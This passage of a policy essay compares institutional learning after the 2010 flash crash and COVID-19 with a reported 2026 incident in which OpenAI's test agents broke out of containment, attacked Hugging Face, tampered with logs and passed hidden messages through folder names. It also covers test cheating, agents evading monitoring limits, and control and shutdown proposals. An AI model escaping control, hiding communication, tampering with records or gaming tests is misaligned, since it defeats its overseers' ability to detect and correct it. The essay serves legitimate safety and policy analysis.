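The American halts did better in March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States. IFLR's *PRIMER* records market-wide halts on 9, 12 and 16 March, and moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* adds a fourth on 18 March. Each stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. These halts suggest that the mechanism works when bad news frightens investors, which is the threat it was originally built for. They provide little evidence of how it would work in another crash that lasts a few minutes and has no news behind it.

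The lessons did not reach every market either. In October 2014, US government bond prices also swung sharply within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events may be part of a "new normal".

### What made learning possible

Regulators adapted to machine-speed trading reasonably well, though slowly and with mistakes. But they had advantages in 2010 that institutions may not have when dealing with AI agents.

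Most of the damage was reversible. The Dow closed only 3.2% down, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades the same evening. The 2026 break-ins were also survivable, but no one can undo the theft of a database. Payments are the nearest equivalent to trades, and a bank that delays a large transfer can still cancel it if it was a mistake.

Exchanges also had precise records. Kirilenko and colleagues could study every account because the Chicago exchange had logged every trade, and traders could not alter the logs. The companies hit in 2026 had good records too, but OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with some of them, and there may be no outside record of an agent that runs on a private machine. Economists were still arguing about Sarao years later despite excellent logs, so such logs are more useful for designing safeguards than for settling who is to blame.

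Trading took place on a small number of licensed exchanges, so Schapiro could gather the heads of the main ones within four days. Officials might be able to do the same with the few cloud companies that host the most capable AI models. Coordinating the hosting firms around the world that will rent a server to anyone would be much harder, since they need no licence and have no common regulator. If only some of them slowed down suspicious accounts, agents could move to other firms, as orders moved to other exchanges when New York switched to manual trading.

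Finally, somebody could stop the market, and a five-second pause in one contract did almost no harm. A single company can also pause its own agents, as OpenAI eventually did. But nobody can pause all AI agents at once, and many of them do jobs that are harder to interrupt than trading. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave other systems waiting for data, much as trading halts in individual shares left funds without reliable prices in August 2015.

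A hosting firm that caps the computing power of new accounts could also use a version of the Chicago pause to limit sudden growth in older accounts. If an account's computing power rose tenfold within an hour, software would hold any further increase until a person reviewed it. Servers already running would keep running, so a false alarm would do little harm.

A capable agent might learn where the limit was and stay just below it. AI agents can assess an unusual situation, which Schapiro said people could do and "pre-coded algorithms" could not. Even in 2010, Sarao's simple program kept its orders a few steps from the market price so that hardly any went through. Limits would still restrict how fast such an agent could grow, but their designers could not count on it to run into them by accident, as the programs of 2010 did.

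## The early response to COVID-19

Governments had weeks of warning about COVID-19, whereas the flash crash was over within an hour. But they could not undo the damage afterwards, as exchanges could by cancelling the worst trades. Governments had also expected something like COVID-19. SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, reached 29 countries and territories in 2003, and MERS, caused by a related virus, appeared in 2012. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X", its name for a dangerous infection nobody had yet seen, to its list of research priorities.

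Two official investigations provide most of the evidence. In *COVID-19*, its May 2021 report to the WHO's member states, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had called for better preparation since 2009, and found that governments never carried out most of their recommendations. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first findings in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). One of her expert witnesses said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

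### From the first patients to the lockdowns

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan, China, send a sample from a puzzling pneumonia patient to a laboratory |
| 30 December | The city's health commission warns hospitals about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments |
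| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 other countries |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |
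| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid contact with others |
| 23 March | The British government orders people to stay at home |

The first week went well. Doctors noticed the unusual cases, news of the hospital warning was online within a day, and health officials in Taiwan read it and emailed the WHO for details.

The official procedures were slower. Under international rules, an outbreak can count as an emergency if it meets two of four conditions: it is serious, it is unusual, it is likely to spread across borders, and it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. The Independent Panel thinks Wuhan's outbreak probably qualified by 22 January. But the WHO's expert committee was split when it met that day and the next, and the WHO did not declare an emergency until a week later.

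An emergency declaration is the WHO's highest alert, and most governments did little in response. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments waited because they did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and work slowed during a school holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

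Many governments took concerted action only in March 2020, after the WHO had used the word "pandemic", which the international rules do not define. Most governments had waited despite an official alarm, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would be slow to react to dangerous AI because there would be no fire alarm.

### Testing only travellers from Wuhan

Governments knew about the disease in January, so they did not fail at level 1 in the simplest sense. But many failed to recognise it once it was spreading in their own countries, because at first they tested only people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan.

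Testing only travellers from Wuhan can produce results that seem to justify the rule. Suppose 100 people in a country have the virus, 20 of them caught it in Wuhan, and half of each group have symptoms. If laboratories test only the travellers with symptoms, they will find ten cases, all in people who had been to Wuhan. Officials will conclude that the virus is not spreading locally, although 80 people caught it that way. An institution could make the same mistake if it looked only for AI agents that behaved like the first ones it caught.

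Experience with SARS made symptoms seem a more reliable sign of contagiousness than they were for COVID-19. People with SARS did not pass it on until several days after they fell ill, so screening and isolation could stop it. Specialists knew that a virus that spread before symptoms appeared would be far more dangerous. On 21 February researchers reported that five members of one family had apparently been infected by a person without symptoms, but testing rules did not change until later.

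Reassuring statements made the early response worse. Around 11 January, officials in Wuhan said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. The WHO warned that the virus might spread this way, but based its advice on the evidence so far. The Independent Panel thinks the WHO could have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until shown otherwise.

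Britain did too little testing to see how far the virus had spread. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, officials realised on 13 March that there were several times more cases than they had estimated.

### A plan for influenza

Britain's response is the best documented example of level 2. The country's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was about influenza. Officials believed it would also work for other respiratory diseases, in line with the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything".

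Government risk assessments described two kinds of outbreak. The 2019 version made these assumptions:

| | Influenza pandemic | Any other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| People ill | Half the population | 2,000 |
| Can anyone stop the spread? | The assessment left countermeasures out | Yes, by basic contact tracing |

Britain had plans for influenza pandemics and for small outbreaks of other diseases, but COVID-19 fit neither. It spread as widely as influenza, but governments could slow it with the measures meant for small outbreaks: testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them. Britain had never planned to do this for more than a few hundred cases. Hallett found no good explanation for the gap between the two kinds of plan. Planners assumed that influenza represented all pandemics, so they saw no reason to prepare for a large outbreak of anything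 else.

The influenza strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever anyone did. It therefore aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks and to encourage healthy people to carry on as normal. When COVID-19 came, the government practically abandoned the strategy and improvised. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that nobody had planned a lockdown or written guidelines for when to start one.

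Public advice was also slow to reflect how the virus spread. Early campaigns stressed handwashing, and on 28 March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It did not clearly accept airborne spread until the following year. Handwashing helps prevent many infections, but it does little against a virus that lingers in the air of a closed room.

However, some of Britain's trouble was not due to naivety. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the Inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller error than planning to manage deaths instead of preventing them. It suited him to blame a plan he had inherited 18 months before the pandemic, but other evidence supports him. In 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The conclusion was that Britain could not cope with a severe one. The government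 set up a board in response, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018. Britain was unready even for the influenza pandemic it expected, so it would probably have struggled with any pandemic.

### The right defences, too small or too late

Laboratory tests were the right tool, and Chinese scientists had developed one by 10 January, but testing on a large scale was much harder. In February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out test kits with a faulty component, and most public laboratories could not use them for weeks. England's public health agency had made no arrangements to expand its laboratory capacity quickly. Hancock said it had refused to involve private laboratories, although it obviously needed them.

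The importance of timing is even clearer in contact tracing. The Independent Panel found that tracing worked very well in countries that started early and did it strictly. Countries that began when the virus was already widespread often failed and gave up. Each new case adds several contacts to trace, and a team that can handle 400 cases a week will be overwhelmed within four weeks if cases start at 50 a week and double weekly.

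Protective equipment ran short too. By March, the world's factories could meet only about 60% of the need. Governments had used up the stockpiles they built after the 2009 influenza pandemic. By April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

These were level 3 failures, because the same tools worked elsewhere. But they were mostly failures of capacity, and a faulty test kit would have been just as useless against a familiar virus.

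### When staying at home did harm

Britain's "Stay At Home" campaign persuaded people to follow the rules of the first lockdown. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that such a simple message risked discouraging people from going out to get medical treatment they needed. This is a small-scale example of over-response, since staying at home during a heart attack is far more dangerous than risking infection.

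Whether the whole lockdown was an over-response is more controversial. The lockdown partly caused a 25% fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020, the largest on record. Officials had not worked out the side effects beforehand, so ministers had no estimate of the harm to compare with the lives a lockdown might save.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) rejects the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong. By then, it argues, infections were growing so fast that anything less would have led to an unacceptable number of deaths. But it blames the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments for leaving themselves no milder option, because earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. If so, the lockdown was an expensive way to make up for earlier failures at the other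 levels.

### What a week's delay cost

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier, on or just after 16 March 2020, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Tanner (2025), in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*, reports this as a 48% reduction, which implies about 48,000 deaths without the earlier lockdown.

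A single week could matter so much because infections grow exponentially. If infections double every week, a lockdown that starts a week late begins with twice as many infected people. If it works equally well, about twice as many people die in that wave.

The exact figure is much less certain than the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives. It comes from a model, and the Inquiry's announcement gave no range of uncertainty. The government had already advised people on 16 March to avoid contact, and the more they did so voluntarily, the less an immediate order would have added. The estimate also stops in July, and some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have caught the virus the next winter, before they could be vaccinated.

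### What SARS and MERS taught

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an independent academic project, ranked the United States first and Britain second in preparedness for outbreaks. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, England's deputy chief medical officer called Britain an "international exemplar" of preparedness in one of the first televised briefings of the pandemic.

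| | Earlier coronavirus outbreak | Rank in 2019 | Official COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | Not ranked | 7 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 9th | About 900 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | None of any size | 2nd | About 73,000 | 1,100 |
| United States | None of any size | 1st | About 350,000 | 1,050 |

Differences in how countries count deaths are too small to explain gaps this large. The Independent Panel found that none of the main preparedness scores predicted how well countries would do. The scores gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to act quickly. The United States had the best overall score even though it got zero for public confidence in its government.

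South Korea had learned from its 2015 MERS outbreak, which began with one returning traveller, killed 38 people and cost more than $3 billion. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards the country built spare hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It was finding and isolating COVID-19 cases in January 2020. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, restricted travel early and could identify, within days, people who might have been exposed.

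Institutions, unlike prey, can copy a defence that others have written down, so Britain could have learned the same lessons without an outbreak of its own. In February 2016 officials met in London for Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS in England, and discussed what South Korea had done. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody was put in charge of the actions, and neither document had been finished when COVID-19 arrived four years later.

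Other differences could explain part of the gap in deaths:

- **Borders.** Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is also mostly an island, and it had no plan for health checks or quarantine at its borders.
- **Age.** COVID-19 mainly killed older people, but people over 65 made up between 16% and 19% of the population in all four places. Britain's high rates of obesity, diabetes and heart disease probably mattered more.
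- **Masks.** People in East Asia were more used to wearing them. Since SARS helped to spread the habit, this is partly an effect of prior experience rather than an alternative to it.
- **Trust.** People who trust their government are more likely to follow its advice, and a successful response can itself create trust.

Experience with SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response to COVID-19. New Zealand had no significant SARS outbreak, yet it chose strict containment and had very few deaths. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, but by the end of 2020 it had lost about 400 people per million to COVID-19, far fewer than Britain but far more than South Korea.

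Experience with quite different diseases also helped. Ebola spreads by contact and kills a much larger share of its victims than COVID-19, but countries that had fought it used what they had learned to coordinate their response, find extra staff and work with local communities. This suggests that experience of organising an emergency response remains useful even if the next threat needs different medicine.

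### Vaccines within a year

The vaccines are the strongest evidence against a gloomy reading. The genome became public on 11 January 2020, and in December Britain became the first country to approve a vaccine that had gone through full trials. The adaptation lag was about 11 months, whereas developing a vaccine had usually taken years.

Researchers had worked on vaccines for SARS and MERS, so they already knew which part of a coronavirus to target. The genome also let laboratories everywhere start work without waiting for patients of their own. But by official counts, COVID-19 had killed about 1.5 million people by the time the first vaccine was approved. In the spring of 2021, fewer than one in 100 people in low-income countries had received a dose.

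Governments learned less steadily than scientists. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast again acted too late or too weakly in the autumn of 2020, although they had seen the effects of delay that spring. All four UK governments applied the lesson only when the Delta variant appeared in 2021, by postponing the end of restrictions while more people got vaccinated. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, the second wave should have gone much better than the first.

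### Foresight without the means to act

Specialists had a name for the threat and a good idea of what it would be like, but their foresight did not give governments laboratories, tracers or the will to use them in February. Detailed foresight even did some harm in Britain, where confidence in one scenario drew attention away from the others. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the Inquiry that part of the answer was to have "building blocks" that could be combined in different ways. This is an argument for the few governments that have begun to write plans for AI emergencies to practise general abilities, such as cutting off a compromised data centre, before trying to predict what the first rogue agent will do.

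The comparison between viruses and AI agents works best when applied to the defenders. Countries hesitate to report an outbreak because they may lose trade and tourism, and AI companies similarly have reasons to play down an agent's escape. Both threats can also multiply while officials argue about them.

The virus and an AI agent are much less alike. An AI agent could read a government's published testing rules and avoid whatever triggers a test, which a virus cannot do. New variants of the virus arose by chance and took months to spread, and a vaccine that worked in one city worked in others. An agent could try a different method within minutes of a failure, and its copies could use different methods from one another.

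In other ways, a virus is harder to stop. It can live in anyone, and nobody could have switched it off in January 2020. An agent needs computers, and at first somebody can usually shut them down, as OpenAI did when its staff saw the warning signs in the summer of 2026. A lost month would matter most if the agent used that time to move to machines its owner does not control.

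## Whether institutions can learn as fast as AI agents change

An institution that handles its first encounter badly may do better at the second, as South Korea did when COVID-19 followed MERS. But a first encounter teaches only under four conditions:

1. The defender survives. A company that goes bankrupt after an attack may have learned a great deal, but it has no chance to use it.
2. Somebody sees the event. Anthropic's models first broke into an outside organisation in April 2026, and nobody learned anything from it until Anthropic searched its records in July.
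3. Somebody identifies the cause. A manager who blames a faulty server for an agent's actions will replace the server and leave the agent running.
4. The next case resembles the last. In early July OpenAI shut down the message board that its agents had made out of files, and within days other agents were leaving messages in the names of folders.

The attack on Hugging Face met the first three conditions fairly well. Both companies survived, Hugging Face went public about the attack, and OpenAI eventually recognised its own agents. Similar cases are common enough to study. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI found in July 2026 that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in hacking tests, in 8–14% of cases. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts involved attacking a system other than the intended target.

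The causes of failures may become harder to identify as companies connect more agents to one another. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems with closely linked parts and little slack, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and people may struggle to understand what went wrong. Jackson expects such accidents to become more common because companies are adding AI agents to systems that are already complex.

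Jackson also suggests, more hopefully, that small but damaging incidents are a sign that people are learning to use a new technology. But he adds that the damage could reach the point where a company, or even a country, cannot withstand any more.

### How much a threat grows during a delay

Institutions can learn the right lesson too late. Suppose the capability of AI agents doubles every *D* months and a defence takes *L* months to build. By the time the defence is ready, the agents are 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as they were when work on it began.

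METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. In its original data, from 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for recent models, and reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

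| Time to build the defence | Growth if *D* is 7 months | Growth if *D* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks, like the first trading halts for single shares | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 11 months, like the first COVID-19 vaccine | 3 times | 7 times |
| 35 months, like the price bands for shares | 32 times | 430 times |

The shorter doubling time hardly matters for a defence that takes five weeks, but it makes a three-year delay about 13 times worse. If the doubling time is four months, any defence ready within four months faces a threat that has at most doubled.

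The doubling time could fall further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate concerns one company's research rather than the length of tasks AI can complete. But if the doubling time fell to two months, even a defence that took only 11 months to build would face a threat about 45 times as large as when work on it began.

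### Why task length is only a proxy

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. The time horizon is usually the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The measurements are rough for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. These errors should have little effect here, because the formula uses only the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

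A more serious doubt is that the trend may not hold outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If Naam is right, defenders have more time than the table suggests.

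METR's update found a similar weakness. Models did well at tasks that a computer can check automatically and worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. An agent would need a good deal of judgement to hide from investigators for months. Breaking in is closer to the work that models do well, because a computer can automatically check whether a stolen password works.

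Threat also doesn't grow in proportion to task length. If a break-in would take a skilled person 120 hours, an agent with a four-hour horizon has almost no chance of managing it. After five doublings the horizon is 128 hours, and the agent succeeds about half the time. Further doublings can at most double that success rate, though they also bring harder targets within reach.

Some defences, such as cancelling a stolen password, stay useful as agents improve, and others improve along with the threat. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research systems to find weaknesses, and those attacks should become more thorough as the models get better. The formula is therefore most worrying for fixed defences that a more capable agent can get around, such as a list of known warning signs or a law that defines AI agents by what they could do in 2026.

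### What followed the July break-in

| Who acted | First steps after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped all work with the model that led the attack within four days | New controls announced, some of them unfinished when OpenAI described them |
| US Congress | Two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after two days | Bill still in committee in late November |
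| European Commission | In talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after ten days, formal questions in October | Still assessing the answers |
| United States and China | Agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September | General statements about guardrails |

Besides repairing the weaknesses that its agents had used, OpenAI locked the model that led the attack in restricted storage and stopped work on models derived from it. It now requires risky code to run inside isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. It is installing decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building a tool that lets staff halt every test of a given type at once. A planned system would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

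OpenAI also tells other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that the attacker has a human's limited attention. This is close to the main argument of those who expect institutions to be naive. But OpenAI then warns mostly about people who will deliberately use groups of agents to attack companies.

Two other changes are meant to give outsiders more access. Hugging Face, whose investigators could not use the leading commercial models, has joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders special access. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sam Altman also promised to let independent evaluators work at OpenAI with access similar to that of employees. Such evaluators might have asked why a test was still running after the alert of 27 June, if they had been free to speak up.

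### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to be able to shut their systems down and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a shutdown. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

The break-in at Hugging Face may not have been a covered incident, because the bill's definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, since the bill limits red-teaming to controlled environments and the agents had left theirs, but the bill puts no such limit on "other structured testing". The bill also applies only to systems that a developer offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted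 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

The exemption also affects shutdowns, because the department can order one only after it finds that a covered incident has occurred. If a test went wrong in the same way again, officials might have no power under the bill to stop it.

A shutdown requirement would not have helped much in July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in June, but the on-call staff decided it wasn't necessary. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI agents cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. OpenAI's agents did seize computers, but he is right that the company could still shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

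The draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it could not reflect lessons from it. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), existed in draft by 23 June. The attack added publicity, but both drafts are evidence of foresight.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) may fit the July case better. It lists loss of control as a critical safety incident separate from actual harm, and it makes an exception for tests only in the item on deceptive models. But as introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. According to a summary that one of its sponsors published in November, a revised version would let stricter state laws stand, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of that month.

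Congress had passed none of these bills by late November. In September the Senate blocked a separate proposal for an emergency shutdown mechanism. Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lieu will then be in the leadership of a Democratic majority, but President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation.

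### Europe's questions and the research exemption

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

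OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission some documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. That is a good question to ask after July, and it would apply to any developer.

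Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue covers tests such as OpenAI's. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once the experiment reaches someone else's database. If the lawyers are right, the Act applies least to models whose developers have switched off their safeguards for testing.

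### The American and Chinese channel, and the models nobody has released

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In RAND's exercise on uncontrolled agents, the most dangerous mistake would have been to blame China for an attack that no government had ordered. A channel could prevent that mistake if officials on both sides respond, even at night, and trust what they are told. When the two presidents discussed AI again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

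In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

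Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects customers, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was also internal. Anthropic concedes that a model is not safe just because it is internal. The Kill Switch Act does not cover models that developers do not offer to others, and the European research exemption may exclude them too. The proposed and existing rules are therefore weakest for the kind of model that led the attack.

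### New defences or more attention

Some of this looks like rapid learning, at a pace that would be extraordinary for a bandicoot population adapting to cats. OpenAI changed how it runs dangerous tests, and Anthropic found its own break-ins within days of hearing about OpenAI's. Within three months, European officials were asking specific questions about containment.

OpenAI's response combines fixes for one incident with practices that should carry over to others. Its network barriers address the route its agents took in July. They would not have stopped AISI's agents later that month, because AISI had deliberately given them access to the internet. But OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a test when they cannot quickly rule out a serious problem would have helped in both cases, as would a tool for stopping every test at once.

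California's existing law did not require a developer to report when its test broke into another company, and the Kill Switch Act might not either. A rule that suited the last case would at least require such a report, so the sceptic gives the legislation too much credit.

OpenAI's measures are real changes in defence, although outsiders must mostly rely on the company's own account of them. Its report lists them under "Changes made" but describes several as still in development. The bills, the European questions and the diplomatic channel are so far mainly signs of attention rather than changes in defence. Attention can lead to defences, but four and a half months had passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December. With a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks agents can complete had more than doubled before the Commission opened a formal case.

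### When there is no second encounter

All of this assumes that people regain control after each incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. In the first case, people can contain the AI system, remove it, recover and prepare better for the next incident. In the second, no response plan helps, and people can't apply what they learned because they never get another attempt.

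Gruetzemacher further divides the costly incidents by whether the AI is working against its controllers. If control fails by accident, for instance because many agents interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. If the AI is resisting, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and power. Responders must remove the AI completely before lifting these measures, because dormant copies could restart the incident.

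The attack on Hugging Face was far below either threshold, since OpenAI regained control within days and the damage was bearable. Learning from a series of such recoverable incidents could make institutions overconfident, because their records would not include an incident that nobody could recover from, as no institution would be left to record it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each serious incident has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The chance that none of ten incidents becomes permanent is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If people learn enough from each incident to halve the risk of the next, that chance rises to about 81%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first incident, and only preparation can reduce that first risk, because there is no earlier incident to learn from.

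For this reason, Gruetzemacher wants to make more incidents recoverable. His proposals include physical switches that let people cut the power quickly, and hardware that will not run an autonomous machine without human authorisation. These rely on physical and mathematical limits, so they should work even against an AI that is cleverer than its opponents. He also wants secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity, because leaders who know that the public can survive a shutdown will be more willing to order one.

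He considers these measures politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of protecting food supplies, which is useful in any disaster. But companies that sell autonomous machines may resist hardware that makes the machines wait for permission, for the same commercial reasons they resist other limits. Even with such hardware, an AI could persuade someone to give permission.

Exercises let people practise for incidents that would be too damaging to go through for real. Girven, of RAND, asks whether human institutions can "learn faster than the technologies they build", and sees exercises as a way to get feedback without a real crisis. His team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios when he wrote. Participants can lose control of an AI in the morning and try a different plan in the afternoon. But they can practise only against agents the organisers have thought of, and an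 agent nobody has imagined would be the hardest to handle.
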